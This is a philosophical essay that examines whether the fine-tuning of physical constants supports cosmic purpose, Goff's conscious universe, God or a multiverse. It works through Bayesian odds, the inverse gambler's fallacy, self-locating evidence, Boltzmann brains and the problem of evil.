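A cosmic mind that contained all of ours might still have no purpose. The main evidence for one comes from physics, where several numbers seem to have just the values that life requires. Theists say God chose these values and Goff says the universe did, but they give little support to either view if they don't need explaining.

### Numbers that physicists can only measure

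The best current theories of particles and the cosmos contain 31 numbers that physicists have to measure because nobody can calculate them from the theories. But physicists can put other values into the equations and work out what sort of universe would result. Lewis, Barnes and Goff (2025), in *Cosmological fine-tuning*, report that almost all of these universes would be much simpler than ours and contain no life. Geraint Lewis and Luke Barnes wrote the part on the physics.

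Goff's example of the strong nuclear force comes from the astronomer Martin Rees. The force's strength is expressed as the fraction of hydrogen's mass that turns into energy when hydrogen fuses into helium, which is 0.007. If it were 0.006, there would be only hydrogen, and if it were 0.008, no hydrogen would have been left for water or long-lived stars. Particle masses have similar limits. If the down quark, one of the constituents of protons and neutrons, were three times heavier, there would again be only hydrogen. If the electron were 2.5 times heavier, there would be only neutrons and no atoms.

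Gravity is about 10³⁶ times weaker than the other forces that affect atoms, which is why stars are so large and last so long. A star's lifetime shrinks roughly in proportion to the strength of gravity, so gravity would have to be about a million times stronger for a typical star to burn for about 10,000 years instead of 10 billion. Rees had this change in mind when he gave the figure of 10,000 years. Goff writes that such short-lived stars would leave too little time for complex life to evolve, but he mistakenly describes the gravity required as "only slightly stronger".

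The most striking number is the cosmological constant, the amount of energy in empty space. This energy, also called dark energy, makes the universe expand faster and faster. Quantum theory seems to predict about 10¹²⁰ times more of it than astronomers observe. With that much, the universe would have expanded so fast that a region the size of the observable universe might contain one electron. Lewis and colleagues accept that stars could still form with ten or even a hundred times the actual amount, but not with much more.

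Philosophy Now's *Does the Cosmos Have a Purpose* wrongly adds that the cosmological constant has to be greater than zero. Matter would have clumped together at least as easily if the constant were exactly zero, and until the late 1990s many astronomers assumed it was zero. The lower limit is a little below zero, below which the universe would have collapsed before life could appear.

Another number is the strength of the Higgs field, which gives electrons and quarks their masses. If the field were too strong, protons and neutrons would not stick together, and the only chemical compound would be hydrogen gas. If it were too weak, protons would absorb electrons and turn into neutrons. According to Lewis and colleagues, the values that allow any real complexity make up less than one part in 10¹⁶ of the range the theory permits.

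### How narrow the ranges are

Whether a range is narrow depends on what it is compared with. Rees's limits for the strong force lie about 14 per cent either side of the actual value, which doesn't sound very fine. The physicist Victor Stenger, replying to Barnes in *Defending The Fallacy of Fine-Tuning* (2012), argues that some of the usual examples are tuned to within 10 to 20 per cent at best, though he agrees that life as we know it would not survive a slight change. Even loose limits are unlikely to all be met by chance if there are enough of them. If each of ten independent numbers had a 15 per cent chance of suiting life, the chance that all ten did would be about 1 in 170 million.

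The astrophysicist Fred Adams has found a wider range of workable values than Rees did. In 2008 he varied the strengths of gravity and electromagnetism and the rate of nuclear reactions over enormous ranges, and found that about a quarter of the combinations allowed stars that run on nuclear fusion. In a 2019 review, he considered universes in which a proton and a neutron don't hold together and universes in which two protons do, which are the changes behind Rees's limits of 0.006 and 0.008. He concluded that both kinds of universe could have working stars. Goff's first example is therefore one of his less secure ones.

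Other estimates give much smaller odds. Goff quotes the physicist Lee Smolin's estimate that the chance of a universe like ours allowing life is 1 in 10²²⁹. Smolin was actually estimating how often there would be stars if the numbers in physics were picked at random. He did not take the result as a sign of purpose, and thought that universes reproduce through black holes. Philosophy Now gives Barnes's figure as 1 in 10¹³⁵. Two of the numbers in physics are enough to produce odds of about this size, since one part in 10¹²⁰ for dark energy multiplied by one part in 10¹⁶ for the Higgs field gives one part in 10¹³⁶.

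In *A Reasonable Little Question*, Barnes argues that physics itself supplies the probabilities. But calculating them requires assuming that the laws keep the same form, that the constants vary independently, and that each constant is equally likely to take any value up to the Planck scale, where current theories stop working.

The estimated chance of life depends heavily on the assumption that all values are equally probable. Suppose the Higgs value could be anything from 1 to 10¹⁶ in some unit, and life requires a value below 10. If all values are equally probable, the chance of life is about 1 in 10¹⁵. If instead the value is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on for every power of ten, the chance is 1 in 16. Adams measured in powers of ten to get his figure of a quarter, which partly explains why it is so much higher than Smolin's.

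Physicists have a reason to prefer the smaller odds for the Higgs field, because quantum effects tend to push its value towards the top of the range. Counting powers of ten also works badly for the cosmological constant, which could have been zero or negative. So dark energy is better evidence of fine-tuning than the strong force or gravity, provided physicists are right about the values it could have had.

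### Whether we would recognise a lifeless universe

These calculations show which universes would have atoms, stars and chemistry. Gough (2026), in *Life, but Not as We Know It*, objects that we have no idea which ones would have life. Many biologists and philosophers define a living thing as one that actively keeps itself going, as a bacterium does when it holds its internal state steady while its surroundings change. This definition doesn't specify a material, size or speed. A universe too thin for molecules might contain huge, slow living things, and a very dense one might contain tiny, quick ones.

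Gough argues that complicated behaviour doesn't always require complicated structure, since starlings in a flock produce intricate patterns by following simple rules. Physicists may also be wrong about how matter would behave in conditions so unlike ours. Even gold behaves in surprising ways. A lump of it is yellow and chemically inert, but clusters of a few hundred atoms suspended in a liquid turn the liquid red or brown and speed up chemical reactions.

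The starlings are not a very good example, because each bird already has a lot of structure. Gough is right, though, that nobody has shown that life needs carbon, water or stars. The objection is least convincing for a universe with far too much dark energy. If an electron is so far from every other particle that none could ever influence it, it can't be part of a living thing of any size or speed.

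### Odds before and after

We can state the argument from fine-tuning to purpose more exactly with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change our confidence in a hypothesis. The University of Notre Dame's *The Fine-Tuning Argument*, a set of lecture slides, explains the rule with a jar of numbered balls. You know that the jar contains either 10 balls or 1,000, and you think these are equally likely. You draw a ball at random and it is number 3. The chance of this was 1 in 10 if the jar has 10 balls and 1 in 1,000 if it has 1,000. Because the draw was a hundred times more probable with 10 balls, you should now think the odds are 100 to 1 that the jar has 10.

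Let F be the fact that the numbers in physics permit life. "Chance" is the hypothesis that there is one universe and nothing aimed its numbers at life. Then:

P(purpose | F) / P(chance | F) = [P(purpose) / P(chance)] × [P(F | purpose) / P(F | chance)]

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which represent how plausible purpose was before we considered fine-tuning. Suppose you gave purpose prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000, and the chance of numbers suited to life is 0.1 if there is a purpose and 10⁻¹⁰ if there isn't. Fine-tuning is then 10⁹ times as probable given purpose. Multiplying the prior odds by 10⁹ gives new odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of purpose.

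The result is very sensitive to what you put in:

| Prior odds of purpose | Chance of F given purpose | Chance of F without it | Odds after considering F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10⁶ | 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,000 to 1 for purpose |
| 1 to 10¹² | 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,000 to 1 against |
| 1 to 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 100 to 1 against |
| 1 to 10⁶ | 0.1 | 10⁻³ | 10,000 to 1 against |
| 1 to 10⁶ | 0.1 | 10⁻¹³⁵ | 10¹²⁸ to 1 for purpose |

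The case for purpose is weaker than Barnes's figure of 10⁻¹³⁵ makes it look, because the chance of F without purpose has to take into account that physicists may be wrong about which universes permit life. If Gough persuades you that there is 1 chance in 1,000 that most universes would contain life of some kind, then the chance of F without purpose is at least about 1 in 2,000, even if the physicists' own estimate is 1 in 10¹³⁵. With the prior odds used here, purpose would remain very improbable. With prior odds of 1 to 100, purpose and chance would end up about equally probable.

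Goff does not estimate the chance that we are wrong to think strange universes would be lifeless, and he would probably say that we can't put a number on our ignorance. But anyone who uses Bayes' rule has to assign one, and it will nearly always be much larger than 10⁻¹³⁵. Our confidence that strange universes would be lifeless therefore matters far more than how small the published odds are.

### What a purpose would lead us to expect

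The other uncertain input is the chance of F given purpose. In Barnes's version of the argument, as Donahue sets it out, this chance doesn't have to be high. Barnes claims only that the chance of a universe that permits life isn't vanishingly small if God exists, but is if nothing beyond nature exists.

Even this modest claim requires some idea of what God would want. Some theists answer the argument from suffering by saying we can't expect to know God's reasons. In his part of the 2025 article, Goff points out that they can't then use fine-tuning as evidence, because if we have no idea what God would create, we have no idea whether God would create life. Likewise, cosmopsychists can't say the universe's motives are beyond us to explain why bad things happen and also claim that it obviously wanted life.

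*Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing* (Barnes, 2017) discusses the philosopher Hans Halvorson's objection that a universe that permits life is improbable however it came about. If so, such a universe might be equally improbable with or without a purpose behind it, and fine-tuning would support neither hypothesis. But an outcome that is improbable when nobody is aiming at it can be quite probable when somebody is, like a royal flush in a poker game where the dealer cheats. Halvorson's objection therefore works only if the proposed purpose gives us no reason to expect life.

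Even if fine-tuning supports purpose, it doesn't show whose purpose it is. Any hypothesis that gives life a chance of 0.1 gets the same support. *Testing the Multiverse* (2017) treats belief in God and Leslie's view that value itself produces the universe as alike in leading us to expect laws that permit life. In their 2025 article, Lewis, Barnes and Goff agree about the physics, but Lewis favours a multiverse, Barnes favours God, and Goff favours a God of limited power who is identical with the universe. Goff therefore has to argue against Barnes's view on other grounds, chiefly suffering.

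In September 2026, Goff still counted fine-tuning as evidence of purpose, alongside a more complicated argument about consciousness. He seems to have had second thoughts about fine-tuning, though, since he also linked to a post he had published with a title that begins "I was wrong on fine-tuning".

In *Review of Philip Goff, Why?* (2024), the physicist David Snoke, who is sympathetic to the intelligent design movement, praises Goff's reasoning about cosmology as logically tight but complains that Goff ignores equally tiny probabilities in biology, such as those for the origin of life. Goff is right to treat cosmology and biology separately. Once living things reproduce, natural selection can build improbable structures gradually, and no comparable process is known to have worked on the constants. How life began is still uncertain, but chemists can investigate that within our universe, and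 an argument from the constants only requires that life be possible.

### Pebbles, neutrons and the value of life

Improbable things happen all the time without needing an explanation. The pebbles on a beach lie in one exact arrangement out of countless possible ones, and nobody wonders why. If they spelled out a long English word, we would assume somebody had arranged them. Goff uses this example to distinguish events that are improbable from events that probably didn't happen by chance. To conclude that an event probably didn't happen by chance, we need something besides its improbability that sets it apart from the other possible outcomes.

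Goff then asks what is special about a universe with life. Suppose the strong force had a value of 0.009, and that only universes with this value contain exactly 10⁸⁰ neutrons. We could call such a universe fine-tuned for that number of neutrons, and it would be just as improbable as ours. But nobody would think it needed explaining, because there is nothing special about that number. Goff concludes that life is different because it is valuable, and that without it the universe might have had no value at all.

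Goff argues that this value has to be objective. His own existence matters a great deal to him, and it was extremely improbable, since it depended on all of his great-great-great-grandparents meeting. Yet it doesn't need a special explanation, because objectively he is no more special than anybody else who might have been born. If life matters only because we happen to like it, he thinks, fine-tuning doesn't need a special explanation either. We should also expect the universe to suit our preferences, since creatures can evolve only where life is possible, and those that do will nearly always value life.

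If value is objective, fine-tuning is more probable given purpose, because Goff's universe acts on value and not on arbitrary desires. Some theories of purpose don't need objective value, though. A programmer running our universe as a simulation might want life in it simply because they find living things interesting.

Doubts about objective value weaken the argument, but the odds can still favour purpose. Someone who thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that anything is objectively valuable would lower the probability of F given purpose from 0.1 to about 0.01. In the worked example, the odds in favour of purpose would then fall from 1,000:1 to 100:1. Allowing a 1 in 1,000 chance that most universes would contain life weakens the argument far more.

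We also need a judgment about value to say what the tuning is for. Shainline's *The universe is fine-tuned for technology, not just life* argues that the constants suit technology as well, and uses this to support Smolin's idea that universes reproduce. Technology depends on many of the same things as life, including complex chemistry and heavy elements, and so do diamonds. We can't tell from physics alone which of these is the target and which are by-products. Goff can rule out diamonds for having little value, but only because he has already decided what is valuable.

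### Ranges that never end

*A Natural Introduction to Fine-Tuning* (2020) raises a mathematical objection. Suppose a constant could have had any value from zero upwards without limit, and all values were equally probable. Any finite range, however wide, is then an infinitely small share of the whole, so the chance of getting a value in it is zero. If life were possible at every strength of gravity up to a trillion times the real one, nobody would call that fine-tuning, yet the chance of life would still be zero.

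No probabilities can work like this. If we divide all the possible values into stretches of equal width, each stretch has a probability of zero, and the zeros add up to zero. But the constant must have some value, so the probabilities should add up to one. We can avoid the contradiction by making very large values less probable, but the answer then depends on how quickly their probability falls, which we can't determine from anything we have observed. *A Natural Introduction to Fine-Tuning* concludes that every attempt to use probability here either fails or just replaces the question with another one.

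Using the Planck scale as an upper limit solves the mathematical problem by making the ranges finite, but it is less clear that it gives the right answer. Our present theories fail at the Planck scale, but that doesn't show that the constants could not have been larger. Barnes can reply that scientists have to choose some range whenever they test a theory with adjustable numbers, and that this works well enough. But they can usually check their choice against further data, whereas here we have only one universe to observe.

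Another reply is to consider only universes fairly similar to ours. John Leslie compared our situation with a bullet that hits a fly on a wall. If no other flies are nearby, we will suspect that somebody aimed, even if flies cover distant parts of the wall. Gough notes that Barnes argues similarly, claiming only that nearby universes would be hostile to life. This avoids infinite ranges, but we must still decide which universes count as nearby. If we count only a small range, the odds against a life-permitting universe will be far less dramatic.

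### The marksmen who missed

Many people reply that we could never have observed a universe without life, so we have no reason to be surprised that ours permits it. In a later essay for Aeon, Goff answers with another of Leslie's examples, slightly altered. Five expert marksmen are about to execute you at close range. They all fire and miss, then reload and miss again. If they had hit you, you would not be there to think about it, but you would still be foolish not to suspect that they were missing on purpose.

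The objection can be put in terms of Bayes' rule. If we take it for granted that we exist, the probability that the constants permit life is 1 whether or not there is a purpose, so the fact that they permit life can't support either hypothesis. But the same reasoning would stop you from learning anything about the marksmen, because your being alive would be certain whatever they had intended. It is better to ask how probable it was, on each hypothesis, that you would be there at all.

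Critics can point out that someone who survives a firing squad existed before the shots and knows a good deal about rifles and how often experts miss, whereas nobody has watched universes get their constants. These differences give us another reason to be unsure how improbable fine-tuning is without purpose, but they don't show that people can never treat their own existence as evidence.

Limits on what we can observe do sometimes affect how strong our evidence is. Goff mentions a survey that shows strong support for the Conservatives, but that wealthy people were more likely to answer. It would have shown strong support even if the party was unpopular, so the result is weak evidence of the party's popularity. The marksmen are different, because if they had been trying to kill you, you would almost certainly not have survived to observe anything.

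### Constants that could not have been otherwise

A future theory might have no adjustable numbers. If the strength of gravity and the mass of the electron followed from the laws of physics as the value of pi follows from the definition of a circle, it would make no sense to ask how probable they were. This has partly happened with the density of the early universe, which used to be a standard example of fine-tuning because it had to be extraordinarily close to a critical value for galaxies to form. Most cosmologists now think that inflation, a burst of very rapid expansion, automatically brought the density close to that value.

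But inflation has its own fine-tuning problem. It left ripples of about one part in 100,000 in the density of matter, from which galaxies later grew. Lewis and colleagues say that if the ripples had been smaller than about one part in a million, matter would have spread out too far for stars to form. If they had been much larger, nearly everything would have ended up in black holes. Cosmologists don't know why inflation produced ripples of the right size.

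Lewis thinks it naive to hope that a final theory would settle the matter, because we could still ask why the universe follows that piece of mathematics and not another. *Testing the Multiverse* similarly argues that if nothing exists beyond the physical world, nothing could explain why the final laws are as they are. We would then have no reason to expect laws that permit life, whereas believing in God or in Leslie's creative value would give us one.

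This reply preserves the argument but creates a considerable problem for it. Physicists can change a number in an equation and calculate what would happen, but they can't list all the possible final laws or say what share of them would permit life. There would therefore be no figure to put into Bayes' rule for the chance of F without purpose.

The cosmological constant shows how much may depend on future physics. The figure of 10¹²⁰ comes from a calculation of how much energy empty space should contain, which exceeds the observed amount by that factor. Something may have selected a tiny value from an enormous range, but so large an error is also a good reason to suspect that physicists have misunderstood empty space and that no such range exists.

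## Whether many universes would explain fine-tuning

If the cosmological constant could have had other values, perhaps it has them in other universes. Supporters of a multiverse believe there are a vast number of universes with different constants. Nearly all of them would be lifeless, but with enough variety a few would almost certainly permit life. Living things can only find themselves in one of those few, just as they can only find themselves on a habitable planet. If this is right, we don't need God or a universe that recognises value to explain fine-tuning.

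### Bubbles and strings

Physicists have reasons to take a multiverse seriously that have nothing to do with life. Alan Guth proposed inflation in 1981 to explain why space is so nearly flat and why the afterglow of the Big Bang is so even. In many versions of the theory, inflation continues forever in space as a whole but stops in some regions, which become separate bubbles, and our universe would be one of them. Guth thinks these versions are the most plausible, because the inflating space probably grows faster than inflation can die out.

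The bubbles might all have the same constants, but Goff (2024), in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*, explains how string theory could make them differ. In string theory, matter consists of tiny vibrating strings, and how they vibrate depends on the shape of extra, curled-up dimensions. There are about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible shapes, each with its own particles and forces, and the high energies of inflation might give different bubbles different shapes. If only one shape in 10¹³⁶ permits life, as the published odds for dark energy and the Higgs field roughly imply, about 10³⁶⁴ shapes would still permit it.

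But string theory is speculative, and nobody has observed another bubble. *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life* (2011) quotes the cosmologist George Ellis, who says that physicists need hypothetical physics to get from known physics to a multiverse. Goff adds that inflation and string theory could both be true while every bubble had the same shape. Some physicists believe the shapes vary, partly because this would explain fine-tuning, so it matters whether fine-tuning is evidence for other universes.

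### A double six in the casino

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1987 that fine-tuning is not evidence for many universes. Gamblers who have lost all night often think a double six is due, which is the gambler's fallacy. Hacking described an inverse gambler's fallacy, in which someone sees a double six and concludes that there have probably been many rolls.

Imagine a casino with 100 tables, where someone at each table rolls a pair of dice once. The chance of at least one double six is:

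1 − (35/36)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.94

With only one table, the chance of a double six would be 1 in 36, or about 3 per cent. So if you hear only that someone rolled a double six at some table, you have good evidence that there are many tables. But if you walk up to one table and see a double six, you learn nothing about the others, because the chance at this table was 1 in 36 however many there are.

Roger White developed the objection in 2000. He agrees that a multiverse makes it more likely that some universe permits life. But we know more specifically that this universe does, and White argues that other universes don't make that any more likely. He also argues that we must not set aside specific evidence in favour of something vaguer. For example, if Adam got drunk last night, it's more likely that somebody in the room feels sick, but your feeling sick is no reason to think that he got drunk. Palonen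 (2008), in *Bayesian considerations on the multiverse explanation of cosmic fine-tuning*, agrees that a multiverse doesn't make the fine-tuning of this universe more probable. Goff now relies on the same objection.

### How you came to see the roll

Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, replies that how we obtained the evidence matters, not how specific it is. He imagines an urn that contains one ball or two, depending on a coin toss. A separate toss for each ball decides whether it is big or small. You open a hole in the urn and a small ball comes out. If the hole is large enough for any ball, you were equally likely to get a small one either way, so you learn nothing about the number of balls. But if only small balls fit through the hole, your chance of getting one was 1/2 with one ball in the urn and 3/4 with two, so the small ball is evidence that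 there were two.

Bradley thinks we are in the position of someone with the small hole, because we could never have observed a lifeless universe. In P. J. McGrath's variant of the dice example, you are asleep and will wake only if somebody rolls a double six. When you wake, you have good reason to think there were many rolls.

White answers with a different variant, in which each of many sleepers has a partner and wakes only if that partner rolls a double six. Rolls by other people's partners wouldn't have woken you, so your waking gives you no evidence about how many rolls there were. White thinks our situation is like this, because if another universe had permitted life and ours had not, other creatures would have existed and we would not. McGrath's version would fit only if we had once been spirits searching for a habitable universe.

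Sleepers exist before anyone rolls the dice, but we did not exist before the Big Bang, so Goff offers an example about someone who did not exist before the roll. Jane learns that her mother's fertility doctor, during a breakdown, rolled two dice and fertilised the egg only because they came up double six. Jane concludes that many other doctors must have done the same. Goff thinks she is plainly mistaken, because other doctors' rolls had no effect on her doctor's roll.

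If thousands of doctors had rolled dice, far more people would discover that they owed their lives to a double six, so anyone who discovers this has some reason to suspect that the practice was common. Goff would say that Jane should consider only the chance that her own egg was fertilised, but that assumes an answer to the question White and Bradley disagree about.

Peter Epstein argued in 2017 that we should describe an outcome only in terms that were available before we saw it. Suppose you hear that some table in the casino rolled a double six, and you decide to call that table Alpha. You now know something more specific, that Alpha rolled a double six, but choosing a name can't remove your evidence that there are many tables. Epstein's rule excludes the name because you chose it after hearing about the roll. The rule would also let us use the fact that some universe permits life. Goff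 rejects the rule, but cases like this one show that more specific evidence isn't always more informative.

### Whether our universe could have been lifeless

White assumes that our universe could have had other constants. Some philosophers disagree, saying that its constants are part of what makes it this universe. If they are right, it could not have existed without permitting life, and the more universes there are, the more likely it is that ours is among them.

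Goff argues that this doesn't fit inflation. The region of space that became our bubble existed before random processes fixed its constants, so it could have ended up with different ones. Two bubbles could also have identical constants and still be distinct. These are good arguments about bubbles, but they don't cover every kind of multiverse. Cory Juhl, who thinks the charge of fallacy fails, concedes that if any exact set of constants is equally improbable, a lifeless universe would be just as good evidence for a multiverse as ours.

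Even if our bubble could have been lifeless, we don't know which bubble we are in. *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell 2021) shows why this matters. Suppose there is either one universe or two, each with a number stamped on the outside. The chance that Universe One has life is the same in both cases. But Roger can't read the number from inside, so he doesn't know that he is in Universe One, and the probability of "my universe has life" need not be the same in both cases.

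### Working out where you are

Philosophers call evidence about your own place in the world self-locating evidence, and they have no agreed rule for using it. Isaacs and colleagues test three rules on a simple model. There is a 2/3 chance of one universe and a 1/3 chance of four. Each universe is a room, equally likely to be any of four colours, with at most one person in it. You find yourself in a black room. Multiplying the odds of four universes by the numbers in the last two columns gives the new odds:

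| Rule | How it weighs each hypothesis | If every room has a person | If each room has a 1 in 10 chance of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized Conditionalization | By the chance that anyone has your evidence | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Self-Indication | By the expected number of people with your evidence | 4 | 4 |
| Self-Sampling | By the expected share of people who have your evidence, counting an empty world as zero | 1 | 3.4 |

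When life is rare, all three rules raise the probability of four universes from 1/3 to about 2/3. Isaacs and colleagues prove that this will happen under any rule that meets certain conditions, provided the number of universes is less than 1 divided by the chance of life in each. One condition is that your evidence depends only on what your own universe is like. The proof also assumes that what happens in one universe has no bearing on the others.

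The rules differ on whether fine-tuning adds any support for many universes. Under Self-Indication it does not, because your being alive would support four universes just as strongly if every room had a person. White had already objected that this isn't really an argument from fine-tuning. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, defend essentially the same rule for cosmology. They weight each possible universe by the number of observers in it who believe exactly what you do about yourself and your surroundings, and argue that this maximizes the expected share of observers who reach correct conclusions.

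Fine-tuning does matter under Self-Sampling, but that rule has strange consequences elsewhere. For example, if humanity will either perish soon or fill the galaxy for a billion years, the rule implies that your being alive this early is overwhelming evidence that humanity will perish soon.

*Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence* defends White by separating the existence of our universe from its fine-tuning. In its example, a separate coin toss decides whether each of two rooms exists, and the person in a room wakes only if a pair of dice comes up double six. The chance that both rooms exist is 1/4. Given that this room exists, the chance rises to 1/2, and under a generalised form of Self-Indication it stays at 1/2 when you learn that you are awake. So your room's existence is evidence for another room, and the lucky roll adds nothing to that evidence.

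Similar versions of the other two rules are less helpful to White. A person who has woken should put the chance of two rooms at 1/3 if everyone was certain to wake, and at almost 1/2 if waking required a double six. Someone who learned that waking had required luck would therefore become more confident that there were two rooms. The charge of fallacy depends on an unsettled choice between rules, although the casino example makes it look like simple arithmetic.

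Simon Friederich doubts that anyone can settle whether many universes would explain fine-tuning. *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument* (Friederich 2018) examines the charge by considering similar problems. Scientia's *A Rare Universe?* describes one of his comparisons, which concerns the conditions that make Earth suitable for life. We can explain them by the existence of many unsuitable planets, or we can call them a lucky coincidence, and he thinks both responses may be coherent. The comparison is slightly too favorable to the multiverse, because astronomers can observe other planets but not other universes.

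### Accidental brains

In 2019 Goff used another objection, that a multiverse would lead us to expect a different kind of universe from the one we see. If there are many universes, ours should be fairly typical of those with observers in them. But Roger Penrose calculated in 2004, for the kind of multiverse physicists favour, that for every observer of an orderly universe as big as ours, 10 to the power of 10¹²³ would see an orderly universe only a tenth of the size. The most common observers would be Boltzmann brains, which are working brains that form by chance out of disorder and last only briefly.

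Such brains are possible because even empty space has a very slight temperature if it contains dark energy. The probability that something with energy E appears by chance is proportional to:

e^(−E/T)

Here T is the temperature expressed as an energy, about 2 × 10⁻³⁴ electron volts in the far future of our universe. For a brain weighing 1.4 kilograms, the probability is roughly 1 in 10 to the power of 10⁶⁹. But if space lasts forever, infinitely many such brains will form, whereas ordinary observers will die out with the stars.

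The formula needs only one universe, and Azhar and colleagues note that standard cosmology has the same problem if empty space is perfectly stable. The physicist Don Page suggested in 2008 that empty space must therefore decay within billions of years. In an infinite multiverse, the proportion of accidental brains also depends on how cosmologists count infinite numbers of observers, and at least one way of counting can make such brains either common or rare. So Penrose's figure is a problem for some multiverse models but doesn't refute the general idea.

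Cosmologists also disagree about what to do with a theory in which most observers are accidental brains. Sean Carroll argues that nobody could have good reason to believe it, since a brain formed by chance would have no grounds for trusting its memories or its physics. Azhar and colleagues agree and would discard such theories as useless rather than disproved. James Hartle and Mark Srednicki would keep them, because they see no evidence that we are typical observers. Azhar and colleagues answer that if we can always suppose we are a rare exception, almost no theory of a very large universe could fail a test.

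Goff's two objections are hard to accept together. To use accidental brains against the multiverse, he has to treat us as a random pick from all observers. But by the reasoning of the casino example, brains in other universes make no difference to whether this one is large and orderly. If he does treat us that way, he is close to accepting Self-Sampling, under which fine-tuning supports a multiverse in the models Isaacs and colleagues describe.

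### What is left for a conscious universe

If White and Goff are right about the fallacy, fine-tuning is not evidence for a multiverse, though one may still exist. Goff notes that White thinks a multiverse of the right kind would undermine the argument from fine-tuning to purpose. With enough varied universes, life would almost certainly appear somewhere by chance, and a purpose aimed only at producing life somewhere would give us no special reason to expect it in our universe. The case for purpose therefore depends partly on what physicists discover about inflation and string theory.

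If many universes explained fine-tuning, Goff's view that the universe has a purpose would lose its main evidence. Cosmopsychism without cosmic purpose would be largely unaffected. If the universes are bubbles in one larger space, the basic conscious thing could be the whole of that space.

Cosmopsychism would become more probable if physicists ruled out the multiverse, but so would the other remaining explanations. Suppose, ignoring pure chance, that you assign a probability of 60 per cent to a multiverse explaining fine-tuning, 25 per cent to God, 10 per cent to a mindless tendency towards life, and 5 per cent to a conscious universe. Without the multiverse, the last three figures rise to 62.5, 25 and 12.5 per cent, so God is still five times as probable as a conscious universe.

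## Whether a universe that seeks value would look like ours

If physicists ruled out the multiverse, the invented probabilities above would make God five times as probable as a conscious universe. But those figures leave out suffering, which Goff considers a major reason to prefer the conscious universe. Suppose the suffering we see is 100 times as probable if a universe of limited power chose its constants than if an all-powerful and perfectly good God did. The odds then change from 5 to 1 for God to 20 to 1 for the universe. If the suffering is only twice as probable, the odds are still 2.5 to 1 for God.

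### Why suffering counts against an all-powerful God

An all-knowing God would know about all suffering, an all-powerful God could prevent it, and a perfectly good God would want to. Some philosophers conclude that a God with all three traits could not exist alongside any evil. *Cosmopsychism and the Problem of Evil* (Cawdron, 2023) distinguishes this from a more cautious argument that appeals only to gratuitous evil, meaning evil that neither secures a greater good nor prevents something worse. William Rowe's example is a fawn that is burned in a forest fire and takes days to die, without anyone ever knowing.

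Theists usually reply that some goods require suffering. People can't be free to choose between good and evil unless they can hurt one another, and nobody could decide whether to help disaster victims if there were no disasters. Snoke adds that an infinite reward after death can outweigh any finite suffering. But compensating people for an injury doesn't make it right to injure them. In his part of the article with Lewis and Barnes, Goff argues that a doctor may not kill a healthy person to save five others with the organs. He thinks a creator likewise may not kill people with hurricanes to give others serious moral choices.

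In *On Philip Goff's case for agentive cosmopsychism*, Chan and Chan (2024) conclude that two important premises of Goff's argument are not rationally acceptable. They criticise his case against theism on suffering and simplicity. On suffering, they reply that harming one person for the sake of others is sometimes right. They think it would be permissible to kill an innocent baby if that were the only way to save everyone in New York, or the whole human species.

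Goff's rule does have exceptions, but an all-powerful God could save New York without killing anybody. The theist needs a good that is great enough to justify the suffering and that even an all-powerful God could not produce without that suffering. Free will might be such a good in cases of human cruelty, but it doesn't justify the fawn's suffering.

The doctor example is a problem for Goff too. Doctors have limited power, and killing the healthy person is wrong even if nothing else would save the five. By that standard, a universe of limited power would also do wrong if it chose constants that it knew would lead to plagues. Parents are a better comparison. They do nothing wrong by having a child who they know will sometimes be ill, because they can't give it a life without illness. We would blame them if they could prevent the illnesses without sacrificing anything and didn't. So Goff can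 still say that limited power excuses a creator, but the doctor example doesn't support that claim.

### A universe that could do no better

In Goff's 2025 account, God can make only a universe whose laws have the same form as ours. God chooses the constants in those laws but can't intervene afterwards. Evolution, with all its suffering, may then have been the only way to get intelligent life ("it was either that or nothing", as Goff writes in *Philosophy Now*).

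Snoke asks why a mind that foresaw so much evil would create anything. The universe Goff described in 2019 couldn't have refused to exist, but it could have chosen constants that produced only hydrogen, and so no life. Goff therefore has to say that a universe with life is better despite the suffering. That is plausible if most lives are worth living, but we don't know whether the countless animals that die soon after birth have lives worth living. Panpsychists may have even more lives to consider. *Panpsychism's problem of evil?* raises the possibility that parts of our brains are conscious subjects whose lives go badly.

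Cawdron's main objection is that Goff's universe partly sets its own limits, because it chose the constants and foresaw what they would lead to. It should therefore have chosen the constants with the best balance of life and suffering, and then prevented as much of the remaining suffering as it could. One case of gratuitous evil would disprove the existence of such a universe, so Goff must hold that ours is the best universe it could have made. Goff came close to accepting this in 2019, and said that nobody had shown that other constants would have been significantly better.

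Nobody can do that calculation for the whole of history, but the universe's perfect foresight makes Goff's position harder to defend. Life requires only that the constants fall within certain ranges. Within those ranges, even a change far too small to affect chemistry would, over billions of years, alter which mutations occur and which animals are born. So a universe that could foresee every history in detail could have chosen constants that never led to the plague bacterium. Goff could reply that the universe can't set its constants so precisely, which adds another limit to its power, or that chance events prevent it from foreseeing exactly which history will follow, which gives up some of its foresight.

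Cawdron also asks why the universe didn't stop the Holocaust by giving Hitler and other leading Nazis a fatal disease. This is a fair question for Goff's 2019 view, which held that the universe chooses everything that happens, within the limits set by the laws of physics. If those laws leave anything to chance, the universe should sometimes be able to help. The 2025 account avoids the question by ruling out all intervention after creation. Goff had said in 2019 that he might have to restrict the universe's powers further if critics found a problem.

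Goff's hypothesis includes an agent that controls the numbers in physical laws and nothing else, and this restriction looks fitted to the facts. Tenants might similarly believe that a kind caretaker set their heating to the ideal temperature before they moved in, and explain a leaking roof by saying that the caretaker could enter only the boiler room, and only before they arrived. They may be right, but the leak is their only reason for believing in those restrictions. Goff has a somewhat better reason for his, since physicists do distinguish the form of a law from the numbers in it, but nothing in physics suggests an agent that controls only the numbers.

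Fitting a hypothesis to the facts makes it less probable to begin with, though it may still be true. Suppose that only 1 in 50 of the ways to limit a universe's power would leave it able to set the constants but unable to do anything about disease, and that we have no independent reason to favour those ways. The odds in the invented example, 20 to 1 for the universe, are then divided by 50 and become 2.5 to 1 for God.

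### Mixed motives and evil gods

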